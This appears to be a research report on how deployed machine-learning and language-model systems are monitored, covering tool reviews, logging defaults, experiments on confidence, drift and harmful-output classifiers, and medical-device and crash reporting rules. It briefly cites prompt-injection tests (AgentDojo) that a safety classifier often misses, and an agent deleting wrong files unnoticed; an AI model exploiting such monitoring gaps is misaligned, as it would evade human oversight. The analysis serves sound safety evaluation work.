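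Fifty of the sources cover generative AI. Of those, 46 are non-academic and 33 are tool websites. The academic sources deal mostly with data quality, drift, predictive performance and fairness, while most of the coverage of safety comes from the non-academic ones. So safety ranks high largely because companies that sell tools for chatbots and agents say their tools check for it.

The tools use fixed rules, trained classifiers, human reviewers or a second language model that judges the first model's answers to detect the harmful or policy-violating behaviour that the review counts under safety. These methods suit a chatbot better than a model that outputs only a credit score.

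Some of the tools, such as LlamaFirewall, NeMo Guardrails and Constitutional Classifiers, are also "guardrails", which block or mask an unacceptable answer before the user sees it. A guardrail can work perfectly without recording what it blocks, but then the team cannot tell whether attempts at misuse doubled last month. A review that counts guardrails as monitoring will therefore find more safety monitoring than a study of logs would.

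### An available feature and its use

Studies can reach different findings about how common safety monitoring is and all be correct, because they measure different things. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 out of 100 teams have bought a tool that can detect abusive text. Forty of them switch the detector on, 20 of those keep its results, and five look at the results every month. A review of tool websites would find that safety monitoring is common, a survey of what teams log would find it in 20 of the 100 teams, and interviews about what teams act on would find it in five.

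Vendors' adoption figures do not show which step most teams have reached. Naveed and colleagues cite Coralogix's claim that over 4,000 teams use its product and Superwise's claim to have monitored more than 10 billion model outputs. Both figures cover whole products, so they would include a customer who charted response times but never used the safety features.

The review also compares how many sources report a problem with how many offer a solution. Four sources report gaps in the monitoring of fairness, safety and other responsible-AI concerns, and 17 address them. By contrast, 31 report difficulty tracing a fault to its cause, and only a few help with that. These counts alone are not enough to conclude that the industry has largely solved responsible-AI monitoring.

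There are two reasons to doubt this. Tool websites rarely discuss unsolved problems. The 39 in the review mention 63 challenges, or 1.6 each, while the eight interview studies mention 44, or 5.5 each. The 17 solutions also cover a narrow range, mostly fairness and harmful content. Naveed and colleagues suggest that this narrow scope, rather than maturity, may explain the low number of complaints, and they list "barriers to adoption despite available monitoring capabilities" as an open problem. The review is not fully independent of the evidence from code and surveys, because one of the four sources that report gaps is the logging study by Foalem and colleagues.

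Someone also has to choose what to monitor. In the review, software handles most detection and alerting, but people select most metrics by hand. A tool may be able to score every answer for abuse, but a hospital has to decide for itself whether missing patients over 75 matters more. That decision adds to the set-up work that survey respondents complained about. Naveed and colleagues warn that a generic configuration may detect technical changes but overlook harm to the people affected.

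### How much evidence supports the products

Of the 94 sources, 78 present a monitoring approach or tool, and the other 16 report on practice. The table shows how the 78 support their claims.

| Evidence | Academic sources | Non-academic sources | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 3 | 42 | 45 |
| Offline or controlled evaluation | 13 | 11 | 24 |
| Evaluation in live use | 8 | 1 | 9 |
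| Total | 24 | 54 | 78 |

More than three quarters of the non-academic sources give no formal evaluation, compared with one in eight of the academic ones. Since most of the safety coverage is non-academic, it probably has less published testing behind it than the coverage of drift or data quality. The products may still work, because a company can test its software thoroughly without publishing the results.

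Published evaluations rarely show whether monitoring protected anyone. Most measure predictive accuracy, speed or data quality. Those that address safety usually report how accurately the tool detects harmful content, not whether a team acted on the results. Vendors' own success stories have a similar emphasis. Sentry, for example, credits its product with a 10–15% rise in productivity and 20–30% faster resolution of incidents.

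Naveed and colleagues did not check vendors' claims or exclude sources for poor quality, because they wanted to cover as much of the field as possible. But they separated evaluated tools from unevaluated ones, which made the table possible. Two of them each extracted data from half of the sources, so some of the classification may depend on who read the source.

### Why the 2025 review found something different

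Most of the same researchers had published a larger review a year earlier. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) examined 136 studies, 100 academic and 36 non-academic. Safety made up 8.1% of the benefits that studies claimed for their monitoring methods, so it looks like a minor concern in this literature.

Safety and risk reduction appear as a benefit in 23 of the 136 studies, or 17%. This percentage understates the interest in safety, because a study could list several benefits. But 22 of the 23 studies are academic, the reverse of the pattern in the 2026 review.

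This is mostly because of the systems under study. About a quarter of the academic studies concern cyber-physical systems, in which software controls a machine such as a car or a robot. In these systems, a safety violation means the system has broken a safety constraint and is operating dangerously. One of the review's examples is a rule that triggers the brakes when an object comes within a set distance, which is very different from a filter for abusive text.

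The review's lists of techniques allow a rough comparison with performance.

| Studies that list a way to monitor it | Academic (of 100) | Non-academic (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 13 | 15 |
| Safety | 19 | 2 |

Safety is ahead of accuracy among academic studies, but accuracy leads by 15 to 2 among the others, which is much closer to what practitioners reported in surveys and interviews. Accuracy is only one of many performance metrics, so the table understates performance's overall share.

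The academic studies, which are the main source of safety monitors, are also less likely to involve logging. About half of all 136 studies describe a way to log what they monitor, but the share is 33 percentage points higher among the non-academic ones. A safety monitor can do its job, such as stopping a car in time, without recording how often it intervenes.

The two reviews differ too much in scope to show that safety monitoring went from an academic speciality to a standard commercial feature within a year.

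| | 2025 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | 100 academic, 36 non-academic | 37 academic, 57 non-academic |
| Large language models | Excluded | Included; 50 sources cover generative AI |
| Methods tested only in a laboratory or simulation | Included; about half of the studies | Excluded unless practitioners developed or used them |
| Typical safety problem | A machine breaks a safety constraint | A model produces harmful or forbidden output |
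| Main source of safety coverage | Academic studies | Non-academic sources |

Adding language models brought in dozens of vendors that advertise content filters. Requiring a link to live use excluded many laboratory studies of cars and robots. Together, these changes could explain the whole shift even if teams still record the same things as before.

Concept drift (a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers) is another example of how sensitive the rankings are. In the 2025 review, 17 studies list a way to monitor it. In the 2026 review, only two sources do, and it ranks last. The choice of sources and the way the researchers sorted them probably account for most of the drop, since practitioners are unlikely to have lost interest so quickly.

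A fairer comparison would use only the kinds of system that both reviews cover. For traditional machine learning and deep learning, the main properties in the 2026 review are data quality, drift, predictive performance, fairness and feature attribution (which inputs drive a prediction). Safety is not among them, so the review provides little evidence that commercial interest in safety has spread from chatbots to credit scoring or fraud detection.

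### What the best-known tools cover

The 2025 review also lists what each tool can monitor. The four tools its sources mention most, Grafana, Prometheus, Evidently and MLflow, are all open source. The table also includes two cloud services.

| Tool | Data | Model behaviour | Operations and infrastructure | Responsible machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus (collects metrics) | no | no | yes | no |
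| Grafana (draws dashboards) | no | no | yes | no |
| MLflow (tracks experiments and models) | no | yes | no | no |
| Evidently (monitors models and data) | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Amazon SageMaker | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Azure Machine Learning | yes | yes | yes | no |

Three of the four best-known tools have nothing under responsible machine learning, and a "yes" in that column may not refer to safety, because the category also includes fairness, interpretability, privacy, trust and environmental impact. The review lists the papers on SageMaker under fairness and interpretability but not under safety.

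A "no" means only that the tool doesn't specialise in that aspect. Prometheus stores whatever numbers a program reports to it, so a hospital could use it to chart how often nurses override the triage model. The hospital's engineers would have to define that metric and write the code to calculate it.

### What comes ready-made

The table shows what the tools can do, not what they record by default. Defaults are easier to see in newer software for language models, where developers have been agreeing on a common set of measurements.

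OpenTelemetry, whose definitions of logs, metrics and traces appeared earlier, publishes "semantic conventions", or standard names for measurements. If a library and a dashboard both follow them, the dashboard can show the library's measurements without the team defining anything. According to the database company Greptime (2026), the group that writes the conventions for generative AI started in April 2024 with the model's name, the time taken and the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

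OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics* defines four metrics for a program that calls a model: token usage, the duration of the operation, the time until the first piece of the answer arrives, and the time for each later piece. All four measure cost or speed, so they would not distinguish an abusive answer from a helpful one of the same length.

Software that follows the conventions may have even fewer metrics. LangChain4j's *Enum Class OTelGenAiMetricName*, a reference page for a Java library, lists two, duration and token usage. *EffGen* (2026) describes a framework for agents that run on small language models. The framework has four metrics, three for response times and one for tokens, and six alert rules. The rules cover high error rates, slow responses, rising costs, two speeds at which a service can use up its allowance of failures, and a "circuit breaker" that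 cuts off a failing component. None covers harmful output, and an agent that deleted the wrong files would probably not trigger an alert if it ran quickly and at low cost.

Traces record more detail. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) explains that the OpenTelemetry conventions treat each agent run, model call and tool use as a separate timed step. The paper's own agents record their model and tool calls this way, so engineers can connect a wrong answer to the step that produced it, but only after someone notices the error.

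A team usually needs the text of an answer to judge it later. The monitoring vendor OpenObserve says that recording prompts and responses is opt-in under the conventions, and *AI Trust OS* (2026) similarly notes that monitoring platforms capture inputs and outputs only "in some configurations". Leaving the text out protects users' privacy. But if a user complains in March about dangerous advice from January, a team that kept the default will know how long the answer took and how many tokens it used, without knowing what it said.

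| Record | What a team has to do |
|---|---|
| Duration of model calls | Nothing beyond connecting the software: OpenTelemetry, LangChain4j and EffGen all have a ready-made metric |
| Tokens used | The same |
| Alerts about errors, delays and cost | Use EffGen's ready-made rules, or write its own |
| Steps that an agent took | Install OpenTelemetry, without which EffGen records no traces |
| Text of prompts and answers | Switch it on, and decide who may read it and for how long |
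| Whether an answer was harmful | Add a rule, classifier, language model or person to judge it, and save the result |
| Human overrides | Record each person's final decision beside the model's output |
| Harm to people | Link outputs to complaints, incident reports or medical records |

The table lists measures in order of increasing work, and the safety measures, all at the bottom, take the most. Even if OpenTelemetry adopted a safety metric, many live systems would not send it until an engineer changed a setting. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* tells existing libraries that use version 1.36 or earlier to keep sending that version unless someone opts in to the latest one.

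### How far defaults could explain the gap

Software defaults are a convincing explanation for why teams that use language models record response time more often than harm. Monitoring software logs response time by default, but to record harm a team must define it, choose a judge and set up somewhere to store the results.

These defaults do much less to explain why teams record accuracy more often than safety. None of the ready-made metrics above measures accuracy either, so a team that tracks the accuracy of a live chatbot has had to build that metric too. MLflow gives teams a natural place to record accuracy scores, and they often have the labels to calculate them, at least during training. Safety has no agreed measure that works for a loan model, a chatbot and a car alike, which is a bigger obstacle than an unchanged default setting.

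One of the surveys took place in early 2022, and the first study of logging in machine-learning code appeared in 2023. Work on the conventions for generative AI began only in April 2024, so their defaults cannot have caused what those studies found. Older tools such as Prometheus and Grafana may have had a similar influence, since they also specialise in operations.

The default metrics in monitoring products could also be mainly a result of teams' priorities rather than a cause of them. Companies build what customers ask for, so if most customers want to know about speed and cost, those will become the defaults. They would still affect a new team that had not yet formed its own priorities.

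Neither review measured how often teams change a tool's settings, so the size of the effect is unknown. A vendor could estimate it fairly easily by giving half of its new customers a dashboard with an empty panel for human overrides and the other half the usual dashboard, then checking after six months how many in each group were recording overrides. If the panel made little difference, the main obstacle would be something other than the default, such as the work of collecting the data or a lack of interest in it.

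## Controlled experiments: how well logged signals predict failures

A team could reasonably leave a signal out of its logs if the signal doesn't predict failures. Teams can rarely learn this from product pages, since Naveed and colleagues found no formal evaluation for most of the monitoring approaches and tools they reviewed. In a controlled experiment, researchers run a model on data with known answers, then count how many failures a signal catches and how many false alarms it raises. Recent experiments have tested model confidence, detectors of unusual inputs, drift scores, and classifiers that flag harmful outputs. Most count wrong answers as failures, and none tracks what happened to the people affected.

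### Confidence

A team can get a confidence score from a language model in several ways. It can prompt the model for one or use the probability the model assigned to its answer. It can also ask the same question ten times and record how many of the answers agree, a method researchers call self-consistency.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that ECE can mislead. A model that gets 80% of questions right and claims 80% confidence every time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. Researchers use AUROC to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is how often that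 bet wins, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared these methods on four recent models, counting a wrong answer as the failure.

| Model | Stated confidence: AUROC | Stated confidence: ECE | Ten repeats: AUROC | Ten repeats: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.774 | 0.260 | 0.870 | 0.076 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.882 | 0.138 | 0.909 | 0.053 |
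| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.827 | 0.196 | 0.919 | 0.036 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.895 | 0.036 | 0.865 | 0.132 |

Repeating the question improved results for three models but worsened them for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Another method, which uses the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true, was nearly useless, scoring about 0.55 on the two models with results.

An AUROC of 0.9 is good enough for some purposes. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5% of the right answers will catch about 57% of the wrong ones. If a chatbot gets one answer in ten wrong, that threshold would flag about 100 of every 1,000 answers, and about 57 of those would be wrong. Reviewers could work with that, but if only one answer in 10,000 were dangerous, false alarms would far outnumber correct flags.

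Calibration matters when a team has a rule such as "a person checks everything below 70%". With enough labelled answers, a team can correct the percentages afterwards. *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025) did this with isotonic regression, which adjusts the scores without reversing their order. This cut ECE from 0.325 to 0.164 but barely changed a measure of how well confidence ranks the errors (0.079 to 0.076, where lower is better). That is expected, because a method that keeps the order can't do much to separate right answers from wrong ones.

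Calibration also varies from model to model. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. A team that switches models should measure calibration again before reusing a threshold set for the old model.

Some results are more encouraging. *Alvorada-Bench* (2025) tested models on Brazilian university entrance exams and found that answers with high stated confidence were right more than 90% of the time. Accuracy also fell steadily as stated uncertainty rose. This is better evidence that stated confidence helps predict errors, since the 90% figure would mean little if the models were right nearly that often overall. The findings may not carry over to live chatbots, because many of the questions users ask them don't have a single correct answer,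 as exam questions do.

### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

A monitor can be very good at spotting unusual inputs but still be bad at spotting wrong outputs. At the fictional triage hospital, a patient aged 103 is unusual, but the model may well sort her correctly. A 78-year-old man with an empty medication field looks like any healthy man his age, so the model wrongly leaves him in the ordinary queue.

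Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested this distinction on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They built three monitors. An operating-conditions monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angles are within the range engineers designed the system for. An unusual-input monitor measures brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edges, and rejects an image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images. A model-failure monitor examines the model's internal values for each runway it detects, and rejects the detection if they don't resemble the values behind correct detections.

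The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The researchers counted an image as a failure if the model missed the runway, marked it too inaccurately or marked one that wasn't there. By this definition, the model failed on 20% of the images. The percentages below follow from their results.

| Monitor | Failures caught | Correct outputs rejected | Share of rejected images that were failures |
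|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Unusual input | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Model failure | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% | 24% |

Of the images that the unusual-input monitor rejected, 21% were failures. Random rejection would have given 20%, so the monitor was hardly better than chance on these images. The three monitors together caught nearly half of the failures, but they rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting that many at random would have caught 41% of the failures.

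Dario and colleagues then corrupted the same images with blur, fog, noise and glare, without resetting the monitors. Under medium noise, the model failed on 60% of images. The unusual-input monitor rejected every image, including the 40% that the model handled correctly, so its rejections didn't show which outputs were wrong. The model-failure monitor caught only 6% of the failures, compared with 20% on normal images, possibly because it examines detected runways and may have nothing to examine when noise hides the runway completely.

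Rejecting every noisy image may be acceptable for an aircraft, since such images are rare and a pilot can take over. Even so, Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good outputs for safety-critical use.

Pedestrian detection has the same problem. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) counted an image as a failure if the detector missed even one person in it. Three standard methods for detecting unusual inputs had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.54 at finding these failures in ordinary photographs. The paper's own monitor, trained on photographs labelled by whether the detector had missed anyone, reached 0.93. It compares the detector's internal values with a second vision model's description of the scene.

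The labels gave their monitor a large advantage over the standard methods, which had only examples of success to learn from. A version of the monitor with a more conventional final stage, trained on the same labels, did almost as well. But the labels weren't enough by themselves, since a classifier that used them with only the second model's description did much worse.

Zimmermann and colleagues set the threshold on held-out photographs from the training collection, so that the monitor would flag 5% of the safe images. They then used the same threshold on six other kinds of image, including cartoons, sketches and photographs taken in bad weather.

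| Images | People found, no monitor | People found in images that the monitor accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 64.3% | 84.5% |
| Bad weather | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| Average of all six other kinds | 29.1% | 34.2% |

The monitor cut the share of people missed by more than half on ordinary photographs, but by about 16% in bad weather. The paper's conclusion also claims 85% on "novel visual domains", but its results contradict this. The bad-weather figure matters most for a car, which will encounter fog more often than cartoon images.

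Methods that detect unusual inputs did better on these other images, with an AUROC of up to 0.69, because an unusual style often caused failures. On sketches, two of the three methods beat the trained monitor. These methods are more useful for catching failures when conditions change than for finding everyday mistakes.

Some systems get much better results by checking each input against the model's own output. *Enhancing Deployment-Time Predictive Model Robustness for Code Analysis and Optimization* (2025) describes a drift detector for models that analyse software. The detector caught 96% of wrong predictions but also flagged 14% of correct ones. It relies on the model's probabilities and did less well where these carried little information.

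### Drift scores and lost accuracy

A drift score compares a whole batch of recent data with older data. One common score is the population stability index (PSI). A team sorts values into bins, such as age groups, and calculates

PSI = Σ_i (a_i − e_i) × ln(a_i / e_i)

where e_i is the share of the old data in bin i and a_i is the share of the new data. If customers used to be split evenly between under-40s and over-40s and the split is now 70 to 30, the PSI is 0.17, just below the usual alarm level of 0.2. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test instead looks at the share of old and new data below each value and takes the largest difference. Neither calculation involves the model or its answers.

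Small batches can trigger drift alarms even when the underlying distribution has not changed. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, drew daily batches at random from the same census-based dataset for 30 simulated days. With 50 records a day, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 200, it did so on an average of 1.6 days. This is consistent with the expected PSI. With ten bins and a large reference sample, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly 9/n for a batch of n records, or 0.18 for 50 records.

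Singh's results for the KS test are harder to believe. They show false alarms on fewer than one day in 30, although a test at the 5% level should produce about 1.5 false alarms per input over 30 days. Singh also reports that a stricter threshold reduced false alarms, but the appendix lists the same counts with and without it.

Even a real change in the data may not affect accuracy. *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples* (2022) found no association between drift scores and forecasting errors, but accuracy stayed so stable that any score had little to predict. *McUDI* (2024) studied models that predict failures in computer systems and found that periods of real drift did not necessarily have more changed inputs than other periods.

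Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, compared drift tests with monitors that measure disagreement, using three datasets on which the model was known to get worse. Their own monitor, D3M, creates many slightly different versions of the model and records the largest share of inputs on which any version disagrees with the original. It raises an alarm when that share is higher than in 90% of samples from ordinary data. The table shows how often four of the monitors raised an alarm with 50 new records.

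| Monitor | What it measures | Heart disease | Everyday photographs | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD-D | Difference in inputs | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| CTST | Whether a classifier can tell old data from new | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Detectron | Disagreement between models | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | Disagreement between models | 69% | 74% | 99% |

On the photographs, both drift tests did worse than a monitor that raised alarms at random 10% of the time would have done. The new photographs differ only subtly from the old ones, but the model does worse on them. Disagreement was a better signal there, because it depends on how the model handles the inputs. However, D3M's results on the heart data varied widely between runs, and Detectron needs the original training data while it monitors, which a hospital may not be allowed to keep.

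Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on real hospital records. A model trained on admissions before 2018 lost almost no accuracy on later ones, and D3M raised fewer false alarms than the drift tests. A model trained only on adults aged 18 to 52 was clearly less accurate when the test data also included older patients, and every method raised an alarm. Drift scores can therefore detect a loss of accuracy when the shift is large enough, but they also react to harmless shifts.

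Some methods estimate current accuracy without new labels, but they work only if the team knows why the data changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with a model that predicts which customers will leave a music service. Importance weighting takes earlier customers with known outcomes and gives more weight to those who resemble current ones. Optimal transport pairs current customers with earlier ones and assumes that each pair has the same outcome even though the recorded values have changed. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

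| What changed | Assume the old score still holds | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A fault set half of the activity records to zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting worked very well when customers' behaviour had changed, but it was worse than doing nothing when the data was faulty. Optimal transport showed the opposite pattern. When both happened together, assuming that nothing had changed would have worked better than either method.

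To choose between these methods, a team needs to know whether the customers or the records have changed. A drift score looks much the same in both cases, but the team could distinguish them with a log of failed data joins, just as a count of empty medication fields would have helped at the triage hospital.

### Classifiers that flag harmful outputs

A team can check for harmful outputs by passing each output to a trained classifier or to a second language model given written rules. Either returns a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", or a score that the team compares with a threshold.

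A classifier's sensitivity can depend heavily on the kind of harm. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a content-safety classifier from Meta, at a fixed setting. On a curated set of violations, it caught 85% and wrongly flagged 9% of harmless cases. On AgentDojo, a test in which attackers slip instructions into an agent's input, it caught 54% and wrongly flagged 10%. It probably caught fewer on AgentDojo because its categories cover harmful content, and an unauthorised bank transfer may contain nothing offensive.

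Classifiers can do much better on the kind of data their developers built them for. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports that its own system flagged 1 of 238 harmless prompts and missed 6 of 369 violations, while a comparison system flagged 85 and missed 57. With one false alarm in 238 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be over 2%. The benchmark was also in-domain, so the results show little about how the system would handle a new type of violation.

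Software can also help find a classifier's mistakes. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained models to predict whether a classifier's verdict was right, then tested them on a dataset unlike those they were trained on. The most consistent methods were 10 to 26 percentage points more accurate than trusting every verdict, though the gains were smaller for better classifiers.

Another approach is to monitor a classifier's scores for drift. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested this in 800 simulated cases where the inputs changed. The monitor eventually raised an alarm in all of them, but only 694 (87%) counted as detections. To count, the alarm had to come no earlier than the change, and the monitor had to raise no alarm on a matching stream of unchanged inputs. Such an alarm means the classifier needs retesting, but it doesn't show which verdicts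 are wrong.

Changing error rates are a particular problem for anyone who charts the number of flags. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers are harmful and the classifier has Llama Guard 3's error rates on the curated set. It will flag 9.8% of answers, and a team that knows both error rates can work back to the true 1%:

harmful share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (share caught − false-positive rate) = (0.0976 − 0.09) / (0.85 − 0.09) = 0.01

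If the type of harmful answer then changes so that the AgentDojo rates apply, the classifier will flag 10.4% of answers. The same formula now gives 1.9%, so the chart shows the amount of harm nearly doubling when it hasn't changed. A team can avoid this mistake by having people check a small random sample of flagged and unflagged answers every month.

### Alerts, later investigation and whether to log

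An alert must be right often enough that people keep responding to it. Alerts based on model confidence can meet that standard if wrong answers are common and the team sets the threshold using recent labelled answers from its own users. A predictor trained on past failures can also meet it in conditions like those of its training data. A classifier for harmful output is suitable for alerts about kinds of violation that the team has tested it on and that aren't extremely rare.

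Whether a monitor for unusual inputs is worth having depends on what happens after an alert. An aircraft can hand control to the pilot, so a monitor that rejects every noisy image may be worthwhile. A bank that sent every unusual applicant to a loan officer would create a lot of work and still miss most of the model's ordinary errors. Drift scores are better for investigating problems than for paging engineers at night. When complaints rise, an engineer can use them to see which input changed and when.

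A weak signal may not justify sending an alert, because false alarms take up people's time, but there is much less reason not to record it, because a confidence score takes up only a few bytes. Records also make better signals possible. Zimmermann and colleagues could train their monitor only because they knew which images the detector had failed on, and a team that doesn't record failures can't do the same.

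Asking a model every question ten times costs about ten times as much as asking it once, and keeping the text of answers for later review puts users' privacy at risk. A safety score that predicts failures poorly may also reassure managers who see it on a dashboard and don't know its error rates.

Teams also don't seem to apply this standard to the signals they already log. Most teams in the focus groups at banks, shops and other companies tracked their models' predictions and inputs, although shifts in these (drift) don't reliably indicate changes in accuracy. If teams left safety out of their logs mainly because the signals were weak, they would probably have left out drift too.

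## Regulators' records and incident reports: what deployed systems reveal

US law requires makers of medical devices and self-driving cars to report certain deaths, injuries and crashes to a regulator, even if their engineers have no use for the information. If teams elsewhere neglect harm mainly because nobody makes them record it, these two industries should have good safety data. They have more than the banks and online shops in the focus groups, but most of it is reports of single events, from which outsiders can rarely calculate a rate.

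### Who has to report a faulty medical device

Under US law, a medical device can be a hip implant or a program that analyzes scans. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these devices, and its *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out who must report what.

| Who | What they must report | To whom | Deadline after learning of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused or contributed to, and malfunctions likely to do so if they happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
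| Manufacturer | Events that need action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health | FDA | 5 working days |
| Hospital | Deaths | FDA and the manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital | Serious injuries | The manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
| Hospital | Malfunctions that injured nobody | Nobody, though it may tell FDA | None |

Manufacturers must also keep a file of complaints and check whether each one must be reported. A complaint can be spoken, and it can concern a device's reliability or performance as well as its safety. A team in one of the focus groups described earlier learned of problems through an angry phone call, which a device manufacturer would have had to record but the team did not.

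Suppose the fictional triage hospital had bought its model from a manufacturer. Two of the patients the model missed after the pharmacy update got worse. If they suffered serious injuries and somebody suspected the model, the hospital would have ten working days to tell the manufacturer. It would not have to report the other ten older patients the model missed that day, who were near misses. The manufacturer might not regard the episode as a malfunction, since the model handled an empty medication field as its designers had intended.

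### What the device reports leave out

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined reports in MAUDE, FDA's database of problems with devices. They linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices, an average of just over one report per device. Most of the reports concern either a laboratory system that identifies microbes (319) or a blood-glucose monitor with a phone app (275). Babic and colleagues also state that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but this is hard to reconcile with their table, in which the four largest product groups account for 82%.

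Many of the reports lack basic facts.

| Field | Missing for AI devices | Missing for devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The 73% may be too high, because the counts given beside it come to 65%, but even 65% is well above the general figure. The missing locations matter most for machine learning. If 30 reports describe the same wrong result, a regulator needs to know whether they came from 30 hospitals or from one hospital whose patients differ from the training data.

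The labels on the reports are also unreliable. Two of the 943 events are labeled "death", and in both a relative had called the company about a death that appeared to have nothing to do with the device. One "injury" followed a heart test that missed a patient's disease, and the manufacturer traced the error to an analyst rather than the software. Many of the malfunctions reported for the glucose monitor were users' mistakes, such as using expired test strips. A heart monitoring system had only two reports, both for failing to send an emergency alert to the intended person. Ranking the products by number of reports would place the glucose monitor far above the heart monitoring system, which may have the more dangerous fault.

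More fundamentally, some failures cannot appear in a report about one patient. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, when only 30 of them have it. One healthy patient doesn't show that the estimate is wrong, because one in five patients given an 80% chance should be healthy. Across all 100, however, the device's estimates have a calibration error of 50 percentage points. The database has no place to record that error, or a higher error rate for one ethnic group. Babic and colleagues also note that doctors who find a triage tool useless may ignore it, in which case nobody files a report.

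### Recalls without a matching report

Recalls offer a rough check on the reports, because a recall shows that a product had a problem, regardless of how it was discovered. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, half within about 15 months of authorisation. Ren and colleagues then searched for each device in MAUDE and in safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries.

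| Where they found safety reports | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| MAUDE and European notices | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 (17%) |
| Neither | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |

Of the devices with at least one report, 27% had been recalled, ten times the share among the others. But 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching report in either source. Some of those manufacturers may have found the fault themselves and acted before it hurt anyone. Ren and colleagues may also have missed some reports, because they matched records by the names of devices and companies. They counted reports from any date up to August 2024, so some may have come after the recall and given no warning of it.

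The overlap between the two sources gives a crude idea of what both missed. If two lists are independent, a standard estimate of the full number is

N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of entries they share. MAUDE has 52 of the devices, the European notices have 41, and 16 are on both, so N is about 133. Ren and colleagues found reports for 77 devices, which would leave 56 devices with problems that neither source recorded. The assumption of independence is doubtful, though. Widely used devices are probably more likely to be on both lists, which would make the estimate too low.

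Reports of near misses seem especially scarce. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review of health-care AI, cites an analysis of 266 reports on machine-learning devices in which 16% described harm and 4% described near misses. Near misses should outnumber harms, since most mistakes hurt nobody. (At the fictional hospital, there are 20 missed urgent cases for every harm.) Classification explains some of the shortfall, because many of the other reports probably concern faults that could have caused harm, but hospitals' freedom not to report malfunctions must also contribute. The review adds that nobody has an estimate of AI-related harm relative to the number of times the devices were used.

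FDA announced in 2026 that a new system would replace MAUDE by the end of May and would release these reports in real time instead of quarterly. Faster publication is useful, but reports will still lack a location when the reporter leaves it blank.

Medicine also reverses the priorities seen in code and surveys, where teams record performance and neglect harm. A device manufacturer must report a serious injury, but FDA has generally only recommended that it track performance after release. *From Bench to Bedside*, an article on regulating health-care AI, quotes FDA's 2025 draft guidance that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan". Such a plan could reveal the miscalibrated device above, which injury reports could not.

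### The US crash-reporting order

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has ordered named companies to report crashes that involve driving automation. The current version of the order, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It treats automated driving systems, which can do all of the driving in at least some conditions, differently from "Level 2" assistance, which controls steering and speed together but requires a human driver to watch the road the whole time.

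| What happened in the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody died or went to hospital, a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or an air bag went off | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| None of these, but a vehicle needed towing | Within 5 days | No report |
| Only property damage, probably over $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
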